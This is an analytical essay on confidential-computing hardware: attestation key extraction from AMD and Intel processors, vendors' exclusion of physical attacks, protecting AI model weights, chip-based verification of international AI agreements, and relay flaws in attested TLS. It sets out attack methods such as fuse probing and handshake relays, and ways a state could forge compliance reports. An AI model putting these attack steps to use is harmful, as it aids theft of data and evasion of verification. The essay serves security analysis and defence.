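The attack did not exploit a firmware flaw, so AMD had no firmware to fix. Shen and Qin recount that the researchers loaded firmware with the highest possible version number and obtained the secrets needed to derive the keys for all other versions. Buhren and Krachenfels signed the title of their paper and published the signature, which anyone can verify with the public keys on AMD's servers. They had also worked out how SEV-SNP derived its keys, and could compute a valid key for any combination of firmware versions on the chips they had attacked.

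An attacker needs physical access to one such chip only once, and can then forge its reports anywhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. The company could point out that its threat model excludes physical attacks, so the versioned keys had not failed against the software attackers they were meant to stop.

### Reaching it by software

That changed for Milan in 2026 with two attacks by Shen and Qin, which they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

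**MilanLaunchy** gives the attacker control of the security processor. AMD encrypted some of Milan's firmware and signed the encrypted file rather than the decrypted code. An attacker who could alter the decryption key could therefore change the code without invalidating the signature. A secret in the BootROM was supposed to prevent this, but every Milan processor had the same secret, so a single leak removed the protection from all of them. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the security processor also checks the code after decrypting it.

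AMD disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021, stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan, and raised the bootloader's version number. AMD can't change the BootROM, which still loads old bootloaders, so an operator can always go back to the vulnerable version. But the BootROM then derives only the keys for that version, and a relying party that sets a sensible minimum version will refuse them. Shen and Qin judge this repair cryptographically sound. Until they found the second flaw, it was a good example of TCB recovery working as intended despite a permanent hardware defect.

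**BadFuse** removes the condition on which that repair depends. The lock on reading the root secret works, but AMD provides a separate circuit for writing fuses so that motherboard makers can set some options of their own. Nothing stopped code on the security processor from using that circuit on the secret fuses too.

An attacker who can only write to the fuses still has two methods of attack. The first uses an undocumented group of fuses in Milan that can hold the fingerprint of a public key. If they are not empty, the BootROM uses that key in preference to AMD's, so an attacker can put in their own key and sign firmware labelled version 255. The second method recovers the chip's secret, and it works because a fuse can change only from 0 to 1. The attacker sets a secret bit to 1 and checks whether the chip's attestation key changes. If it does, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1.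 AMD had designed an error check for the secret that would have made such tampering much harder, but had left it switched off. The second method presumably leaves the chip unable to produce valid reports, since its secret no longer matches the one AMD knows, but by then the attacker has the original secret and doesn't need the chip.

Asad and colleagues cite the extraction of this secret as proof that a failure of AMD's trust anchor is more than hypothetical.

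### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD answered that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD wrote that the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that was already public. AMD's 12 May security brief, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware.

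In SEV-SNP's threat model, the attacker may own the server. Modern firmware resists MilanLaunchy, but an owner can install an older version that doesn't. Cloud companies have this control, and so does anyone who buys a used Milan server. Modern firmware is a reasonable defense against an intruder on someone else's well-kept server, who would have to downgrade it without the owner noticing.

AMD's argument is also circular, because it uses the 2021 mitigation as a reason to ignore an attack that defeats that mitigation. The mitigation protects customers because old firmware cannot produce the keys for new versions. BadFuse, run on old firmware, yields the secret from which anyone can compute those keys. Shen and Qin base their case on this point. AMD promises rollback protection in its SEV-SNP white paper, but on Milan an attacker can now roll back the firmware and still sign for the latest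 version.

There is something to be said for AMD. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one model of one generation, which is five years old, and the flaw in the fuses was of no use without a way to run code on the security processor. And perhaps AMD saw nothing useful to do. The remedies that the researchers propose are mostly for future chips:

- Block writing to the secret fuses, and enforce the error check.
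- Remove the option of trusting a different public key.
- Include the public key in the derivation, so that firmware with another signer gets different secrets.
- Derive the keys from a hash of the firmware itself and not only from its version number. Tampered firmware would then get the wrong keys, but new firmware could no longer sign for older versions, and AMD could not release several builds under one number.

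AMD could still have told relying parties what the attack means for them. A report from an unknown Milan processor no longer proves which firmware the processor runs, or even that a processor made the report. Since each processor family has its own intermediate key, a relying party could fairly easily refuse reports from the whole Milan family. For the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors, which have the same defective BootROM and no versioned keys, AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the flash memory. This is sensible advice for an honest owner, but an owner who wants to carry out the attack can ignore it.

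### What a vendor can and cannot replace

The history so far sorts the parts of a TEE fairly cleanly.

| Component | Replaceable in existing machines? | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and microcode | Yes | Relying parties must refuse the old versions |
| Attestation keys | Yes | The secret they come from must still be secret, and the flaw that leaked them must be closed |
| Certificates and revocation lists | Yes | Relying parties must fetch the new ones |
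| BootROM | No | A new processor |
| Secrets in fuses | No | A new processor |
| Memory-encryption hardware | No | A new processor |
| Data already disclosed | No | Nothing brings it back |

The lower half of the table limits what can be repaired in the upper half. New firmware can work around a defect in the BootROM, as AMD's did in 2021, but only by using keys derived from the fuses. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, a report by the security company Positive Technologies, describes the same limit for Intel's management engine, a separate security subsystem, where a new version number repairs a firmware flaw but not a leak of the fused secret.

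Disclosed data is the most serious loss and the easiest to overlook, because a successful TCB recovery can seem to resolve the compromise. SGX.Fail warned users of an affected service that their past transactions might be exposed. Updating the service could protect future transactions, but anyone who had kept the old encrypted records and obtained the key could still read them. Similarly, re-encrypting a model's weights under a new key helps only if nobody has already copied them.

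### Revocation needs detection

If one chip's secret leaks, the vendor can put that chip on a revocation list. According to heise online, Intel certifies each machine's key to allow this as well as attestation. Buhren and Krachenfels describe AMD's old Chip Endorsement Key as impossible to revoke.

To revoke a stolen key, the vendor has to know which chip it came from. Researchers tell the vendor, as Buhren and colleagues did when they gave AMD the keys they had extracted in 2019 so that it could revoke the certificates. A thief won't report the theft, which leaves little trace because the stolen key still works in the original machine and a forged signature is mathematically as valid as a real one.

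The vendor does not see the forgeries either. Relying parties can check Intel's reports themselves, so the reports do not pass through Intel, where someone might notice an odd one. AMD's service receives requests for certificates, but these look the same whether the report is real or forged. A relying party might become suspicious if the same chip identifier appeared in two places at once, or if a chip reported firmware that its owner had not yet installed. But each relying party sees only the reports it receives, and a careful attacker would use a stolen identity sparingly.

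Firmware version policies don't stop a forger who holds the root secret either. The forger chooses the version numbers in the report and has every reason to choose the newest, which relying parties are most likely to accept. Raising the minimum version shuts out honest operators who are slow to update, while the forger only needs to change a number and derive another key. The same policy works very well against an attacker who has stolen only the attestation key for one firmware version, but the relying party cannot tell which secret was stolen.

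An alternative to waiting for a revocation is to accept only processors that somebody has vouched for. TechRadar Pro's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes a workaround proposed after the 2021 attack, in which the cloud company would keep a list of its trusted keys and check customers' attestation requests against it. Buhren confirmed that this would work, but stressed that it did not mitigate the original attack and that customers would have to trust their cloud company. AMD declined to comment on the workaround.

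### Keys that a whole generation shares

A revocation list is of little use if every chip of a given type shares the leaked key. Intel has two documented cases of this. Losing the private keys that sign Intel's certificates would be far more serious, but neither case involves those keys.

Intel encrypts a chip's secrets before writing them into fuses, because a laboratory with an electron microscope can see which fuses have burned out. Each chip has its own secrets, but the key that encrypts them is built into the hardware and is the same for a whole generation of chips. In March 2025 Positive Technologies reported that one of its researchers had extracted the Fuse Encryption Key of Intel's management engine. An attacker also needs a separate flaw to obtain the encrypted secrets. Positive Technologies knew of two such flaws, which Intel could fully remove only in newer chips.

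Intel responded in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that all the flaws dated from 2017 to 2021 and had mitigations. It said that the researchers had physical access and that the maker of their test machine had skipped a recommended manufacturing step. Intel also said that fully updated and properly configured systems were not susceptible.

The other key protects SGX. In 2024, Mark Ermolov read the root keys out of Gemini Lake processors, but they were encrypted. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* explained that they were useless without the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit key in the processor's circuitry, which Ermolov did not have. Intel (2024) agreed, and added that even a decrypted key would apply only to the individual system. On 31 March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key as well.

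An attacker who has the wrapping key still has to read the encrypted secrets out of each chip they want to impersonate. But exposure of the key removes the last protection for those secrets across the chip generation, and Intel cannot replace the key because it would have to change both the circuitry and the fuses. Unmitigated Risk quotes Ermolov's conclusion that the hardware root of trust "is not unshakable".

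Intel (2026) again pointed to physical access, old flaws and a badly configured machine. This is reasonable advice for a PC owner, since a well-configured machine does protect its own secrets, but it is less reassuring to a relying party. An attacker who wants to forge reports can choose the machine, skip its updates and take as long as they like. If every chip shares the same key, one poorly maintained machine is enough to expose it.

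Intel could still change its advice to relying parties, and said it would update its attestation service to refer to a security advisory when a report comes from an affected platform. Some of these processors no longer receive regular security updates. The practical damage is probably small, because Gemini Lake chips went into inexpensive PCs and small devices, and Intel says TDX is not affected. Unmitigated Risk says nobody has publicly shown the same extraction on a Xeon, but expects research to keep moving in that direction.

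## Whether physical attacks can be left out of the threat model

Intel responded to Ermolov partly by noting that he had physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to the attacks on the memory bus. On 28 October 2025, the day researchers disclosed TEE.fail, AMD announced that it planned no mitigations "since physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel wrote that the work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". The Hacker News (2025) reported that Arm took the same position on Battering RAM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD also took this position on DDRop.

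Intel gave fuller reasons in its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", so it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier used to track a security flaw. A customer who relies on CVE lists could easily miss both attacks.

The vendors' argument runs roughly as follows:

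1. Server TEEs are meant for guarded data centres.
2. Whoever runs the data centre keeps people from tampering with the hardware.
3. Therefore the chip needs no defence of its own against someone who can touch it.

### What the exclusion buys

Vendors have good reasons to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. Intel's old integrity tree covered only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and a large language model needs hundreds of times more. If every server processor had this protection, all customers would pay for it, including the many who worry about hackers but not about technicians with physical access. Data centres already have guards, and guarding one building is cheaper than hardening every processor inside it.

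Protection against software attacks alone is also worth having. A remote attacker who breaks into the hypervisor, or an administrator who logs in remotely, should find only encrypted memory. Such attackers can reach thousands of servers at once, whereas a physical attacker has to install an interposer in each server by hand, unless the attack steals an attestation key. Vendors can also fix most flaws that software alone can exploit, but they generally can't fix those that require physical access.

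Asad and colleagues write that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. The attacks do show that the vendors were right not to promise protection against them, but by this reasoning no successful attack could ever count against the exclusion. Whether the vendors' remaining promise is enough for a customer depends on how hard the excluded attacks are to carry out. They were easier to ignore when the equipment was expensive than they are now that De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the board designs and firmware for DDRop's cheap interposer.

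Asad and colleagues say that AMD has "begun narrowing the category" of physical attacks it excludes, citing the start-up check against BadRAM. Firmware could stop BadRAM but cannot stop TEE.fail. The vendors' exclusions therefore seem to reflect what they can practically fix as much as any principle about who should guard the hardware.

### One company in two roles

Asad and colleagues explain that when one company both runs the hypervisor and owns the building, AMD's threat model treats it as trusted in hosting the hardware but untrusted in operating the hypervisor. A developer who rents a server from that company has to assume that it might copy the weights through software but would never do so by physically tampering with the hardware.

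Asad and colleagues treat technicians who can touch hardware that isn't running as untrusted, and trust the host only to leave running hardware alone. But a technician would normally switch a server off before fitting an interposer, which operates once the server is back on. The technician is untrusted under this threat model, yet the processor has no defence against the interposer.

The case for TEEs also contains a tension. Asad and colleagues find background checks and access audits inadequate against the hypervisor because they are "administrative rather than cryptographic", yet the same measures protect the server from its technicians. It is fair to ask why measures that are good enough against technicians aren't good enough against the hypervisor.

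A cloud company can reply that different employees administer the host's software and handle its hardware. This separation helps because TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the software as well as physical access, so a technician who fits the interposer needs an accomplice among the administrators. If the company keeps the jobs apart and logs who enters the data hall, one dishonest employee can't carry out the attack alone, whereas without the TEE a single administrator could commit the theft unnoticed.

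Audits and contracts add less. DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install, and the job would look to a bystander much like replacing a faulty memory module. To catch it, an auditor who visits twice a year would have to open the right server while the interposer was in it. A contract lets customers claim damages, but only if they discover the theft. In the DDRop attack on another customer's virtual machine, the researchers copied the memory and then restored the original records, so the victim's attestation status looked the same as before.

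Separating roles protects a customer from the cloud company's employees, but none of these controls binds the company as a whole. If managers decide to read a customer's data, or a government orders them to, they can assign one person to the hypervisor and another to the rack.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, has a more modest view of the technology's purpose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at Ritual, a network built on TEEs, quotes her as calling it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary. She describes the purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She thinks no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. Her defence of excluding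 physical attacks is better than the vendors' own, because she admits that the customer trusts the cloud company and explains why that trust might be reasonable.

### A large cloud with guarded halls

The argument for leaving out physical attacks is strongest for the large cloud providers' data centres. According to the Ritual post, a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. A stranger with an interposer would not get near a server. Almost all the difficulty of the attack lies in reaching the machine, since the post reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

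Some physical attackers don't need to break into a data centre. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers considered rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement to be realistic attackers, along with anyone who could alter memory modules during manufacture or shipping. The cloud company's own staff would install an altered module without knowing that it had been tampered with.

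It is hard to say how much weight compelled access deserves. The Ritual post notes that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters require a company to hand over records and forbid it to tell the customer. But a demand for records is very different from an order to fit a circuit board to a server, so this figure is little evidence of the risk of an interposer. The post also suggests that a government would prefer quieter methods, such as altering firmware or capturing data as it enters or leaves the TEE.

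Users of an AI service are in a weaker position than its developer, who can at least choose the cloud company and negotiate a contract. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) observe in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that current TEEs protect a workload from other tenants, but any assurance they give outside users also relies on the cloud provider. Intel advises relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", which is hard without knowing where the platform is located.

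Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is still reasonable for most customers of a large cloud, because they face many more attackers who can break into software than who can plant someone in a data centre. It is a poor choice for a developer whose model weights a foreign intelligence service wants to steal, since such services routinely do things like recruiting two employees or intercepting a delivery.

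### Networks that anyone may join

Some blockchain networks used TEEs to avoid relying on guarded data centres. Anyone could join with their own machine, as long as it produced a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors design server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system whose operators could profit from such an attack. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum transactions each month, and anyone who sees a large pending purchase can buy first and sell at the higher price the purchase causes. Allen and colleagues note that block builders now use trusted computing to construct nearly half of all Ethereum blocks.

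Flashbots, the research organisation behind BuilderNet, replied that Chuang and colleagues had attacked a test instance in a laboratory. Operators of the real system need permission to join, must run their machines in approved clouds, and must connect from approved internet addresses. According to Flashbots, a forged report would therefore not be enough to get in, and an operator without physical access could not mount the attack.

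This is a fair defence of BuilderNet. Flashbots also concedes the researchers' main point, since it doesn't rely on a valid report to keep dishonest operators out. BuilderNet has gone back to the guarded facilities that the vendors' argument requires. Flashbots wants to open the network to more participants later, and acknowledges that each step will need stronger guarantees.

WireTap is the clearer example of an attack on an open network. The Ritual post describes how the WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged report and received the seed from which the network's secrets are derived. They recommended that networks stop allowing "arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". According to the post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission controls or added them. Secret now lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join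 without individual approval, while others must be on a list or approved by a vote. The post's author has an interest in the subject because Ritual has the same problem, but the concession goes against that interest.

Adding operators makes false results easier to catch but shared secrets more likely to leak. Suppose each of *n* operators is independently dishonest with probability *p*. If all run the same calculation and compare results, a false result goes unnoticed only when every operator is dishonest, which has probability *p*ⁿ. If all hold the same secret, it stays secret only when every operator is honest, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 operators and a 1% chance of dishonesty for each, a false result would practically never pass, but the secret would stay safe only about 37% of the time.

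The vendors' argument fails at its first premise in an open network, where the operator may be an anonymous person with a server at home and a direct financial reason to attack it. Neither Intel nor AMD claims that its processors are secure against such an operator.

### Model weights on a customer's premises

A bank or hospital may want to run a language model on its own servers so that its data never leaves the building. The model's developer would then have to send the weights to a machine the customer owns, and might hope that a TEE would keep the customer from copying them.

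The TEE can protect the customer's data from the developer's software if the customer controls what that software can send out. It gives the developer much weaker protection, because the customer runs the hypervisor, owns the building and can take their time dismantling the server. A list of approved chips doesn't help the developer, because the customer can attack an approved chip. PowerDVD similarly relied on SGX on PCs its customers controlled, and researchers got past it.

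A reputable bank is unlikely to build an interposer to steal a model it has already licensed. The developer relies mainly on the contract and the bank's reputation, and the TEE mainly protects the model from dishonest employees and intruders in the bank's network. If the customer is unknown, or its government wants the model, the developer has little reason to expect the weights to stay secret.

### Chips as inspectors of their owners

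States that agree to limit AI development would need a way to check on one another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that ordinary inspections would be of limited use because inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Several proposals therefore rely on the chips to supply the evidence.

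*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms, including hardware-backed workload certificates. These certificates depend on secure boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next, and are close to remote attestation with a foreign government as the relying party. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms called flexHEGs to AI chips. These could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. The paper argues that the major powers would struggle to find an institution they all trusted, so the mechanism itself should serve as the trusted third party and check compliance without exposing any side's secrets.

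Such schemes reverse the vendors' second premise, because the state under inspection controls the data centre and its guards and has more reason than anyone to tamper with the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring for violations implies "a different kind of threat model", in which the chips' users may be the attackers. Secret evasion could bring large economic or military advantages, so governments would have strong motives to tamper, and protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable.

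Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, and each declared server must regularly report which program it is running. By forging a launch measurement, as in DDRop, the server's operator could run a forbidden program and report a permitted one. By stealing an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, the operator could have a separate computer send the permitted reports while the declared server did something else. Neither attack was on an AI chip built for verification, so they don't prove that such a chip would fail. But small university teams carried them out on small budgets, so rivals cannot base an agreement on the TEEs now sold in servers.

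Servers that a state never declares would send no reports, so an agreement would also need a way to account for the chips in circulation.

TEE threat models also trust the chip vendor, so a rival state would have to believe that the vendor's own government would never ask it to forge attestation reports. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the United States could give NVIDIA a defence contract to design verification hardware and use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritise it. This might well be the fastest way to get the chips built, but China would have little reason to trust them unless its own experts could examine the design and test randomly chosen chips.

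The proposals acknowledge that the hardware may not be ready. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an earlier report's conclusion that such mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), many AI chips can already perform the necessary cryptographic operations, but it is unclear how well they would withstand a deliberate attack, and new chips may be necessary. The paper rates the feasibility of that step as medium and estimates that it would take one to three years. For flexHEGs, it expects the main difficulties to be designing and verifying a secure processor and building tamper-proof enclosures.

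### Seals and enclosures

Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes video surveillance, seals and special packaging in this category, which it considers highly feasible within one to five years. It adds that these measures help catch violators but don't prevent tampering, so an agreement would have to pair them with enforcement.

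Detecting tampering after the fact may be enough to enforce an agreement to limit training. If a forbidden training run takes three months and inspectors check the seals every month, they can report the tampering before the run finishes, but yearly inspections would be too late. Detection is nearly useless for protecting model weights, however often inspectors come, because the weights may already have been stolen by the time anyone sees a broken seal.

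Tamper-responding hardware acts during the attack. In a typical enclosure, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the device, and a battery-powered sensor monitors the mesh. If someone cuts or drills through it, the sensor triggers the device to erase its keys. On a rented or customer-owned server, this could destroy the key to the weights before the intruder connected anything to the memory bus. To prevent that, the attacker would have to get through the mesh without triggering the sensor, which is much harder than plugging a board into a memory slot.

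Manufacturers have long built such enclosures for small devices that hold cryptographic keys. An AI server is less suited to one because it needs thick power cables and a lot of cooling, and technicians have to replace failed parts. Every opening for a pipe or cable is a place to attack, and every repair would presumably require a trusted person to open the enclosure and load new keys. A false alarm would shut down an expensive machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests regular audits against standards adapted for AI hardware from FIPS, the US government's requirements for cryptographic devices.

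The threat model could in principle expand to include physical attacks, but Rezabek and colleagues think this is less likely than better information about where a machine is located, because it would require new TEE designs. They mention an intermediate option, Apple's approach for its own AI servers, in which an outside party certifies the site and the hardware, and sensors detect physical access. Flashbots launched the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims at open hardware that would withstand attacks by its owner. One of its projects would regenerate the signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon whenever the chip needs it. The chip would then have no stored key to read out, and probing would tend to destroy the variations. The Ritual post describes this as a four-year programme.

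TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that a researcher read data from one of AMD's older programmable chips by shining light through the back of the silicon. AMD called the attack "outside the threat model" and advised customers at high risk to consider tamper-responding enclosures or protective coatings. It has since announced Versal TR, a family of chips for defence, finance and industry with a second piece of silicon bonded over the exposed back. Sensors in this layer monitor for physical attacks, and the chip will not start if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. AMD plans to deliver samples in the second half of 2027 and says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are not server processors, and a server with the same protection would still need an enclosure around its memory modules, because sensors on the back of a chip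 would not detect an interposer in a memory slot.

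## Valid reports from the wrong machine

Servers that can withstand their owners are still years away, so a relying party who fears an interposer has to find out who has physical access to the machine. A valid attestation report is no help with this, although people often take it to settle three questions at once:

- *What code is running?* The measurement answers this, provided the root of trust works.
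- *On which chip?* The chip identifier and the vendor's certificate answer this, with the same proviso.
- *In whose hands is the chip?* The report contains nothing about this.

The relying party also has to be sure that the machine described in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. Researchers showed in 2026 that a common way of checking this has a flaw.

### Binding a report to a connection

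Attested TLS combines an attestation report with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake:

1. The client sends a random number and a key share *gˣ*, where *x* is a secret number.
2. The server answers with its own key share, *gʸ*. Each side combines its secret with the other's share to get the same value, *gˣʸ*, which an eavesdropper cannot compute.
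3. The server sends a certificate containing a public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the application data from *gˣʸ* and the handshake messages.

On the web, an outside authority signs the certificate to confirm that the public key belongs to a domain name. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) introduced RA-TLS, a variant in which the program in the TEE puts its attestation report, which includes a hash of its public key, into the certificate. The client relies on the report instead of an outside authority, and the TLS software needs no changes. The paper already warned of relay attacks, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's evidence.

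If the program prepares its certificate before anyone connects, an attacker can reuse it. The security company Trail of Bits found this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's AI service, which runs in AMD confidential virtual machines. Someone who broke into a TEE once could have kept its report and TLS keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed this before launch by including the client's random number in every report. The TEE therefore has to get its report during the handshake, which is called intra-handshake attestation.

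### Diversion to another genuine TEE

In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the client to a different TEE that runs the same software, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk abstract from SoS-VO, reports that a formal analysis found such attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard for attestation during the handshake.

Two machines in different data centres can look the same to the client. Usama and Peg (2026) gave two reasons in a conference talk. The certificate doesn't come from a public authority, so it doesn't authenticate anyone's identity, and the measurement doesn't cover the server's hostname.

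Whether this matters depends on the threat model. Sakurai argues that once a client has accepted a program's measurement, it doesn't matter which TEE runs the program, unless someone can physically attack the substitute machine. For a developer worried about interposers, that exception includes the most dangerous case. A domain-name certificate would help against an outsider who redirects traffic, but not against a dishonest operator, who controls the name and can point it at any machine.

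### Relaying a report from the right machine

In a relay attack, the client receives a genuine report from the intended machine but sets up its encrypted connection with the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, consider a data owner who connects as a TLS client to a TEE at an infrastructure provider, and an attacker who has the private key that matches the TEE's certificate.

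1. The client connects to the attacker and sends its random number and key share.
2. The attacker passes the random number to the real TEE, which returns a report covering that number and its public key.
3. The attacker sends the client this report with a key share of their own, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The client finds the right measurement, random number and public key, and a valid signature. It then encrypts its data with keys that the attacker shares.

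The developer's exchange with the rented AI server has the same weakness, because its report also covers a random number and a public key. A correct report shows that the TEE created the connection's key, but the developer has to assume that the key is still secret.

The researchers considered four values that might work better in the report: the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate random number for attestation, a value that both sides derive early in the handshake (the "early exporter"), and the server's public key. They tested each value alone, and also tested the attestation number combined with the early exporter, with the public key, and with both, for a total of seven methods. They used ProVerif, a tool that assumes the cryptography is perfect and searches for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated security goal.

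*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven failed. The researchers wanted the report tied to the key that encrypts the application data, and concluded that attestation during the handshake may not be able to do this alone. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) attributes this to timing. The TEE produces its report before that key exists, so the report cannot refer to it.

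### How serious the relay attack is

The attacker needs the connection's private key, which should never leave the TEE. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* states this condition for Cocos AI, the first product to receive a public vulnerability number. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) scores the severity at 7.5 out of 10 but also rates the attack as highly complex and requiring local access.

TEE.fail showed that an attacker can obtain the key with an interposer. Sardar and colleagues stress that physical access isn't necessary, because the key may be predictable if the virtual machine's random numbers are poor. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but don't claim that it exposed any particular product. Staleus, in which ETH Zurich researchers biased a customer's random number generator through the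 hypervisor, suggests another route, though nobody is known to have combined it with a relay.

The key's lifetime also matters. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a TEE that creates a new key pair for each connection request. An attacker would presumably have to extract or predict each key while the client was waiting, which is much harder than stealing one long-lived key. However, participants in IETF discussions have pointed out that generating a report during the handshake adds a delay that an attacker could exploit.

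The researchers compare their score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked, 5.3 for BadRAM and none for TEE.fail, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unconvincing. TEE.fail has no score only because vendors exclude physical attacks, and it could supply the key that the relay attack needs.

The draft's count of published advisories should also be treated with caution. It lists 14, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw. One of the most severe, in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, concerns a different problem, in which policies fail to detect substituted software images. Another is a programming mistake that let Cocos AI accept reports whose data field was empty. The analysis itself is better supported. It passed peer review for ESORICS, a European security conference, and according to the draft, other IETF participants reproduced the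 results.

### What the makers did

Abstract Machines, which makes Cocos AI, acknowledges in *TLS and TEEs* that the researchers showed all current implementations of this kind to be vulnerable. The draft by Sardar and colleagues records the following responses up to September 2026.

| Product or specification | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Advisory in March 2026, two further critical advisories in August |
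| Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Draft standard for attestation in TLS | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Relay advisory in July; still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |
| Privasys, a set of TEE libraries | Acknowledged in July; two libraries moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
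| Meta's Private Processing | No acknowledgement listed; still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |

Meta's white paper correctly says that fresh random numbers stop an attacker who has stolen a certificate's private key from replaying an old report. They don't stop a relay attack, because the real TEE supplies a new report with the right number.

### Attesting after the handshake

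Sardar and colleagues want developers to move attestation to after the handshake. By then, both ends share a secret that is unique to the connection, and the TEE can include a value derived from it in the report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections with the client and the TEE, each with a different secret. The value in the TEE's report therefore doesn't match the client's connection, and the client rejects the report. Trail of Bits recommended a similar approach to developers.

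*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another repair, TLSLatch, for services whose software is hard to change. TLSLatch proves that the server's key share *gʸ* originated inside the protected virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until this check succeeds. Someone with the certificate's private key would then also need the secret *y*.

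Van Lare, an executive at the confidential computing company Anjuna, suggests attesting each TEE before any connection exists and giving those that pass a shared secret to authenticate their connections. He is right that the flaw is in the protocol and not in the processors, a distinction that press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* tended to blur. But he also claims that his company's approach makes diversion impossible because an impostor machine cannot attest. A genuine TEE in an attacker's possession can attest, so it would also receive the secret unless someone checked which machine it was.

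A connection protocol can't solve that problem. It also can't stop an attacker who has stolen an attestation key, because the attacker can write any connection's secret into a forged report.

### Ways to show who holds a machine

Someone who knows where the machine is has to vouch for it, and most proposals do this through the chip identifier. Much of the available comparison between them comes from Sakurai, who favours his own design, TEE Anchor. It works in four steps:

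1. The organisation that manages the machine obtains a report or vendor certificate from it, checks this against the vendor's root certificate and copies out the chip identifier.
2. It signs the identifier with its own certificate authority and publishes the resulting certificate.
3. The relying party performs ordinary attestation.
4. It checks the organisation's certificate and compares the identifier there with the one from attestation.

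The organisation signs the identifier rather than the attestation key because the key changes with every firmware security update. The design adds only the organisation to the list of trusted parties and works with Intel, AMD and Arm. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX and 5.5 on SGX. These timings don't cover guarding the building and keeping an accurate inventory of what is in it, which are the main expense.

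Intel's **Platform Ownership Endorsements** follow almost the same procedure. The owner collects an identifier that Intel includes in each machine's PCK certificate, then signs an endorsement containing it. A relying party compares the identifiers in the two documents and has to trust the owner as well as Intel. Any organisation should be able to issue endorsements, and the software comes with Intel's attestation tools, but the mechanism covers only SGX and TDX. The extra check should add about as little overhead as TEE Anchor's, since it also verifies a signature and compares identifiers.

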